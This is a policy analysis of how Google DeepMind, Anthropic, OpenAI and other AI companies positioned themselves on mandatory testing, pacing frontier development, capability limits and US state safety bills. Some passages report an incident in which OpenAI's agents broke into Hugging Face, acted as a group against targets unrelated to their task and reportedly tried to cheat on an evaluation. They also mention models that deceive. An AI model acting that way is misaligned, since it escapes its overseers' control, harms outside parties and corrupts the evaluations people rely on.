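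His reason is that companies are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race and that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. If things became serious enough, the standards body could even coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Industry funding is the obvious weakness, because a handful of companies would supply most of the examiner's budget. A developer could not, however, shop around for a lenient examiner, as it might with private auditors. Hassabis also proposes that developers help design the early tests. Later, the examiner would write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

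The plan commits Google DeepMind to little. The company had already agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so the voluntary stage would not be much of a change, and Hassabis does not say what the company would do if nobody created the new body. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that the body should be running within months, ideally before the end of the year, and that the other major lab leaders agreed with the idea at a high level.

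Altman had already proposed an international body in the *Financial Times*, after a G7 meeting where the heads of leading AI companies discussed common standards. According to Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, this US-led forum would set standards, analyze risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and contrasted it with Hassabis's FINRA model and Amodei's aviation regulator model. The three men disagreed about whether government alone should have the final say, but none wanted a broad crackdown on AI.

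Altman's proposal would give other countries a reason to join by offering access to American technology. Hassabis's plan gives them less reason. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and noted that China wanted a global organization open to every country. Altman's incentive, though, works only if Washington will withhold good models from countries that stay out, and if those countries can't get something similar elsewhere. Lehane wanted the proposal to rest on federal legislation, so it commits OpenAI to very little until governments act.

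### September 12 and the calls to slow down

The idea of slowing development was already spreading inside the companies. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that some OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, an Anthropic employee resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives".

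On September 12, a few days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed him the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, the Hugging Face break-in alarmed him because the agents had worked as a group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

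Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He says models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He thinks even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

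His plan has three parts, which need increasing amounts of cooperation:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone, and asked governments to require it of others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
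- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators are a bigger concession than the outside review in Anthropic's June framework. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. They could also report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its promises. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

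Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that he welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company acting alone needs neither, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is legally riskier, because antitrust law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. Altman's remark therefore does not explain how OpenAI could join the kind of industry-wide limit that Amodei wanted.

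He also made clear that he meant a slowdown, not a halt. He wrote on X that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have significant costs. Musk's support for a slowdown did not by itself commit xAI to any measure, including embedded evaluators.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the most prominent dissenter. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that he pushed back against a coordinated slowdown and described his vision of AI's future as more optimistic. It also reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. They have a point, since any company can slow down without its rivals' permission. But OpenAI had just failed to contain its own models, and Amodei says similar,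 less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Commercial pressure also makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had only just decided to put off its own offering for the year while it worked on safety. The White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. To address competition with China, Amodei proposes starting with the easiest agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest.

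He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Inspectors could count missiles, but it is much less clear how they would measure the pace of research inside a foreign AI company.

On September 23, Altman and Amodei repeated their calls for pacing to the United Nations Security Council. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, while Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models since their first calls for pacing. These releases broke no promise, because neither man had promised to stop releasing models, but they show how little a general commitment to pacing rules out. On September 22, Trump had told the UN that the United States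 "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, audits, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace frontier development. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

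Outsiders can check those promises more easily than a pledge to be careful, especially if the embedded evaluators are free to report violations, but the promises remain voluntary. Critics also question the strategy behind them. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull the industry toward better practices by being a successful, careful competitor, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this encourages everyone to race toward superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the safety practices competitors copy are inadequate. Amodei says that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, but a less powerful one.

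### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The limits would be set relative to people's abilities, and could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before exceeding each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

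A capability limit is a stricter rule than the advisory CAISI evaluation in OpenAI's June blueprint. It would restrict what a company may build, and a company without adequate safeguards would have to stop at that limit.

Altman and Brockman think limits would be necessary even if researchers made AI share human aims. They write that something "vastly beyond our understanding" might still be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want the same rules for all companies so that the cautious ones don't fall behind.

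They also say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. That is a sweeping commitment, but there is not yet any way to tell if OpenAI has broken it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. The post says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh a reading of the principle, but it fairly describes the post's immediate effect.

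### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed the idea on November 22 and published OpenAI's scores.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, and a lower score is better.

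Suppose a test consists of two tokens, and the model gave the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16. Because there are two tokens, we take the square root, 1/4, and then the reciprocal, which gives a perplexity of 4. This is about the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

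Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. In the example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. OpenAI measures loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

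That looks like a small improvement for such a large change in ability, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. Companies might agree, for instance, that nobody may train a model with a loss below 0.70 until its monitoring meets a certain standard, but they would not know in advance what a model at 0.70 could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

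In comments collected in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, argued that perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in state law. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a better model with the same amount of computing. Lower perplexity would show that improvement, which a compute threshold doesn't detect.

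The same article describes a serious problem with perplexity. It measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and does not capture gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for good answers and successful actions. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A limit based only on perplexity would have had almost no effect during that period. OpenAI also admits that its test uses a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of the measurement.

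### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that it misses reinforcement learning. He compares loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

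| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

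Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. For example, a company near the limit might train on less code and get a worse score on a test made of code, without making the model much weaker at other things. Even if companies are honest, comparisons between them are unreliable because each company tests on its own code. Kaplan says outsiders can compare how quickly the companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

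He also worries that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face incident gives some support to this concern, because reinforcement learning trains models to get high scores and those agents were reportedly trying to cheat on an evaluation.

Kaplan instead proposes using several measures together, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He again suggests that embedded evaluators could check the figures. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays.

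The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss "and other measurements", so he did not want to rely on perplexity alone, and Kaplan does not object to limits as such. Neither company has published a number at which it would stop. In an interview published on December 7, Pachocki still described the stopping point as something the industry "must establish".

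### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon on mandatory testing

Of these five companies, only Google DeepMind has a leader who has publicly taken a clear position on mandatory testing. A search for statements up to early December 2026 found none on the subject from Microsoft, Meta, xAI or Amazon.

| Company | Latest statement on mandatory testing | Reason given | Closest related statement or action |
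|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | July 2026: frontier models should have to pass a standards body's tests once the tests work | AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it | Signed the White House accord in September |
| Microsoft | None found | None found | Agreed to voluntary CAISI testing in May |
| Meta | None found | None found | Zuckerberg endorsed voluntary audits in September |
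| xAI | None found | None found | Musk backed slower development on September 12 |
| Amazon | None found | None found | None found |

The White House accord is the closest the companies have come to a common position. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies signed it on September 29, and that it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the White House meeting. Zuckerberg said at the meeting that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and control, and that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

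His support for the accord is compatible with his opposition, two weeks earlier, to a coordinated slowdown, because the accord lets companies keep developing at their own speed. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

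Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence that Meta or xAI would accept a test they could fail. The White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, which would force the companies to say whether they support the same duties when a government can enforce them.

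## Letters and endorsements on state transparency bills

State legislators have already asked the companies to accept legally enforceable duties. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 it supported frontier AI laws in three states and was asking California to toughen its own. Anthropic hesitantly supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and now backs a Massachusetts proposal that OpenAI and Google oppose. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have written much less under their own names, and trade associations have made most of the public objections.

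### Two letters on SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on August 21, 2024, to oppose SB 1047. In the letter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued against regulating them at the state level. The bill covered the risk of models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and California's attorney general and a new state board would have enforced it. Kwon wanted federal agencies to handle those risks because they have the security expertise. He warned that states competing for the same few experts would spread that expertise too thin.

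He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. States could still regulate narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

The federal measures Kwon cited have not held up well. He pointed to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the companies' voluntary commitments and several bills in Congress. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported in May 2026 that Trump had signed several orders to unwind Biden-era AI rules and that Congress had yet to pass any meaningful AI safety law, so a state that deferred to Washington in 2024 would still have been waiting for one.

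Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom on the same day as Kwon's letter. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Amodei told Newsom the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. Anthropic had helped shape the amendments. A year later, Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because it liked the central idea but feared that precise tests would quickly go out of date.

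### SB 53: a request for substitutes and an endorsement

OpenAI's next letter went to Newsom on August 11, 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53* noted that the letter did not name the bill. In it, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed either a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as OpenAI's with CAISI, or a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice. Companies can use the code, which is voluntary, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

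Lehane's main reason was to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. He added that national bodies can run tests that need sensitive information, which a state "simply cannot do", and that Chinese companies would benefit if state rules slowed their American rivals. He also wanted to exempt smaller developers, and warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) said this 1970s law had made it much harder to build housing in California.

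In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds objected that Lehane was calling a substitution "harmonization". Two governments harmonize their rules by aligning definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork, and each can still enforce its own law. Under Lehane's proposal, signing one document would have fully satisfied the other government.

If a developer had signed a CAISI agreement and let the agency test its model for help with biological weapons, California would have counted the company as compliant. But the test might be classified, and it would not have produced a public safety framework or protected an employee who reported a danger. If the company later broke its own safety promises, the attorney general would have had little to enforce. The EU's code covers safety practices more broadly, but nomadsvagabonds points out that it leaves public disclosure largely optional.

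California gave the companies a small part of what Lehane had requested. SB 53 as signed lets them meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, but its other duties still apply. Legislators also removed the audit requirement and, according to nomadsvagabonds, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, after those changes. It said it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred the bill's reliance on disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also worried that competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and wanted a law to hold all of them to the same minimum.

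Anthropic also warned that a compute threshold could miss some powerful models. It asked for developers to publish more detail about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. KQED described Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill, which still faced opposition from large business and technology groups. The endorsement came in the last week of the legislative session, when it could still affect the vote and Newsom's decision.

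OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web. When the company later described itself as a supporter, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called this "a little funny". Calvin is not neutral, because OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on the law. But the timing supports his criticism, since backing an existing law is much easier for a company than helping to pass it.

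### Reverse federalism as a strategy

By May 2026 Lehane was presenting OpenAI's work in the states as a plan. He told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that California and New York were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. If enough large states copied one another, they would create the national standard that Congress had failed to pass. He said he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they didn't let people sue over violations.

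Lehane also said that OpenAI had been especially successful working through governors, who worried that strict laws could hurt their states' AI economies. Politico reported that the California and New York laws largely reflected the company's preferred policies after substantial input from its lobbyists. Calvin said OpenAI had weakened New York's RAISE Act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's law. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Hochul's office did not comment.

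This history makes OpenAI's support for RAISE hard to interpret. New York's legislature originally required audits, and *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a report by the newsletter Transformer that industry opposition led to their removal. OpenAI now says it supports the law, but the law is much closer to California's than the version legislators first passed was.

In July, Lehane said he wanted every state to require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would make the laws diverge. He also said states should stay out of national security decisions and highly technical reviews of models. Kwon had defended much the same limits in 2024. OpenAI had come to accept state laws requiring disclosure and compliance audits, but it still wanted the federal government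 to handle technical evaluation.

Calvin thought that reverse federalism seemed "kinda like normal federalism". He has a point about the name, since states often try out a policy before Congress adopts it. But the plan has a further step, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as writing the state laws into federal law and then preempting the states. That gives a company a strong reason to influence the first few state laws, because their wording could become the national rule.

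### Illinois

OpenAI first supported a very different bill in Illinois. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have needed a public safety plan. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that the bill included no way to enforce the plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

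Anthropic opposed the bill in April 2026. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local government relations, said that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which combined a safety framework and incident reports with protections for children.

OpenAI defended SB 3444 at first. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach among states, and that the company's silence on the shield had led some people to misunderstand its position. Lehane called the blanket support an oversight, according to WIRED. That may be true,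 but it would be odd for a developer to overlook the provision most valuable to it.

The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which grew out of SB 3261. OpenAI told legislators that the bill would help create a national standard for the most capable models. Fernandez said it would set a minimum for every leading developer. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI were among those who recommended or requested the May amendments. The amendments clarified who could conduct audits and what the audits should include, but also delayed the deadline to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert does not say who asked for which change.

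OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence that the company had changed its position than its belated support for California's SB 53. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 before it passed, and the bill required audits that the company could have tried to remove by asking Illinois to copy California's law. Calvin had expected OpenAI to do that, and said he was pleasantly surprised.

### Massachusetts and the California bills of 2026

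The Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every 120 days to assess catastrophic risks from their models, according to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese-language summary. OpenAI still doesn't want states to require regular technical evaluations. Developers would publish the results, but the state could not use them to stop AI development. The proposal uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as the existing state laws, and fines could reach $3 million, as they can in New York and Illinois.

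Anthropic supports the proposal because it thinks companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. An amendment offered in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would also have developers publish a risk report, the central document in Anthropic's June framework.

OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, on August 18 and 19. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois. According to CFi.CN, OpenAI's reason was that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could help defenders. But an evaluation every 120 days need not delay a release unless developers had to wait for the result or the evaluators took up the time of staff preparing the model.

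Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described the Massachusetts proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. The state's Senate passed it in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the bill will expire if they don't agree by January 5.

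On August 21, two days after its second letter to Massachusetts, OpenAI asked California to go further than Illinois in another respect. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that SB 53 require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for signs that they could get around another organization's security. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web called it the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

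The request did not fit well with OpenAI's advice to Massachusetts to follow a common model. It also came with only days left in California's legislative session, so it had little chance of success. Calvin still welcomed it, because many policymakers were only beginning to understand that a model can be dangerous before release.

On September 9 Lehane endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would create registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. The other two were SB 1119, on young people's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes. Lehane said that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

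Capabilities may well have changed OpenAI's position on those bills, but Lehane did not say which capabilities he meant. They also can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had endorsed audits in Illinois in May, before Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. All four California bills had already passed the legislature, but OpenAI could still influence Newsom. He signed two of them, according to Stanciuc, who did not name the two.

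OpenAI endorsed SB 813 but would still prefer the federal government to require technical assessments. It thought California could help build a national system until Congress acted. This can be reconciled with its position on the Massachusetts legislation because, as Lehane describes them, SB 813 would identify qualified evaluators, while the Massachusetts legislation would force developers to use evaluators every four months. His statement that OpenAI supports "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation does not commit the company to supporting model testing, because an annual audit like Illinois's checks compliance and need not include such tests.

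### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the trade associations

Among the other companies, Google has taken the clearest position, at least on the Massachusetts bill. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute between Anthropic and other large technology firms over the evaluation requirement, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* names Google and OpenAI as opponents. Neither article gives Google's reasons the way OpenAI's letters give OpenAI's.

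The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and other large technology companies fought SB 1047 hard. Musk, however, posted on X that California should probably pass it. A search up to early December 2026 found no letter or endorsement from Microsoft on any of the state bills discussed here, and none from Meta or xAI on the bills that followed SB 1047.

Several trade associations opposed Illinois SB 315. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, dated June 2, 2026, Bos (2026) asked Governor JB Pritzker on behalf of NetChoice to veto the bill, or at least to remove its audit requirement. She added in a footnote that the letter's views do not necessarily represent those of NetChoice members. On the day of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google and Amazon among its partners, had asked legislators to reject the bill. Its chief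 executive, Adam Kovacevich, said the bill would force companies to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors". *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) also lists the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the opponents.

The Chamber of Progress's letter doesn't show that Google and Amazon share its position on the Illinois bill, though they may. An association's members have different interests, and a company can fund its general work while disagreeing with it on one bill. A company that does agree still benefits, because it can oppose a popular safety law without signing anything.

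### Positions bill by bill

The table covers only what companies said or wrote for themselves. The trade associations' letters do not appear in it.

| Bill | Company and date | Stance | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | OpenAI, August 21, 2024 | Opposed | Security and competitiveness call for federal rules | OpenAI |
| | Anthropic, August 21, 2024 | Cautious support after amendments | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Campus Technology |
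| SB 53 (California) | OpenAI, August 11, 2025 | Asked for substitutes for state compliance, without naming the bill | Avoid duplicate rules | Lehane |
| | Anthropic, September 8, 2025 | Endorsed | Requires disclosure of all large developers without prescribing methods | Anthropic |
| | OpenAI, after September 29, 2025 | Supported the signed law | A step toward a national standard | The Next Web |
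| | OpenAI, August 21, 2026 | Asked for amendments | Models can cause serious incidents during development | Engadget |
| RAISE (New York) | OpenAI, by April 2026 | Supported the law | State laws can inform a national framework | Munis |
| | Anthropic | No letter found | | |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | OpenAI, May 2026 | Endorsed | Helps create a national standard | Schweikert |
| | Anthropic, May 2026 | Endorsed | Sets a minimum for every leading developer | WIRED |
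| Massachusetts proposal | OpenAI, August 18 and 19, 2026 | Opposed frequent evaluations; supports annual audits | Would slow cybersecurity models; states should match Illinois | CFi.CN |
| | Anthropic, by August 20, 2026 | Supported | Companies should not be the only judges of their own safety | CFi.CN |
| | Google, by September 3, 2026 | Opposed | None reported | PYMNTS |
| SB 813 (California) | OpenAI, September 9, 2026 | Endorsed | Can help build a national assessment system | Lehane |
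| AB 1405 (California) | OpenAI, September 9, 2026 | Endorsed | Part of a wider system for AI safety | Lehane |

### Conflicting rules and state expertise

A company can obey the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without breaking any of them. Reporting incidents fast enough for New York also meets California's deadline, and an Illinois audit breaks no rule elsewhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called them essentially a national framework. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois also reserves AI regulation to the state, so its cities can't add their own rules.

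In a 2025 post, OpenAI supported the patchwork argument by citing about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and warned that "some subset" could become law. That count doesn't show how many of the bills would apply to frontier developers or contradict one another.

The argument is stronger when it concerns cost and inconsistent interpretation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still describe an emerging patchwork. New York and Illinois both charge developers for the regulator's work, and officials in different states could interpret phrases such as "materially increases" differently. Massachusetts would add about three evaluations a year to the annual audit in Illinois. This is a real burden, though each new duty would fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The burden also results from states improving on one another's laws, as OpenAI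 asked California to do.

OpenAI's claim about expertise was more relevant to SB 1047, which would have given a state board and the attorney general a role in judging catastrophic risks. It is a weaker objection to the laws that passed, because none of them requires state officials to test a model. Nomadsvagabonds accepts that California shouldn't run tests involving classified biological threats, but argues that the state can require public safety protocols and protect whistleblowers.

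Enforcement can still require technical knowledge. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards against biological misuse and the state suspects that the company's filters were too weak, someone would have to explain to a court which safeguards are appropriate. California could hire an expert for one case, but it would compete with CAISI and the companies for the same people. In Massachusetts, private evaluators would supply much of the expertise. They might lack classified information about weapons, which is OpenAI's best argument for keeping at least some evaluations federal.

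### Small firms

OpenAI, NetChoice and a coalition of startups have warned about the burden on small companies. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, told Illinois legislators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers.

The laws mostly avoid this problem, because a startup with $20 million in revenue would only have to file incident reports and make some basic disclosures. OpenAI's warning made more sense when SB 53 had a $100 million threshold, though few people would call a company that size an early-stage team.

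Kudon replied that companies that adapt existing models could fall under the definition of a frontier developer, and that $500 million in revenue would become less unusual as AI companies grew. The revenue threshold resolves most of the first concern. The second is stronger, because the amount in the law is fixed. If a company had $100 million in annual revenue and tripled it each year, it would pass $500 million within two years. It would then be a substantial business but might still have far fewer compliance staff than Google.

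The revenue threshold would also protect the smallest developers from the monitoring costs Darren Kimura warned about in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report, unless California extended OpenAI's proposed rules to them.

### Rigid tests and existing practice

Amodei's objection to "precise tests" is sensible because a good AI test can become useless within a year, but it applies only loosely to SB 1047, which let developers write their own safety protocols. The bill's firmest requirements were a way to shut the model down, an outside audit and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. State regulations could have made the details more rigid later.

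SB 53 leaves the tests to the developer, so a company can promise very little. The NYU center gives the example of a framework under which a company "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could never find a violation of that sentence, because the company complies whether or not it asks an expert.

Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal suggests a solution to this problem. A law can require an outside evaluation and let the evaluator choose tests that suit the model. Companies would lose some control over how outsiders judge them, but legislators wouldn't have to update a list of tests every year.

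Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It acknowledged in an earlier response to the governor's working group that not all companies had published a safety policy. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* adds that companies that publish safety reports sometimes fall behind on their own commitments. A law that requires existing good practices can therefore change how less careful companies behave and keep careful ones from quietly dropping those practices later.

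Critics see the same claim as a sign of weakness. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called SB 315 a positive development but worried that its modest standards could become the long-term norm. Stanciuc made a similar point about OpenAI's September proposals, saying that a well-funded lab already follows nearly all of them, while a smaller competitor might have to build a department to do the same.

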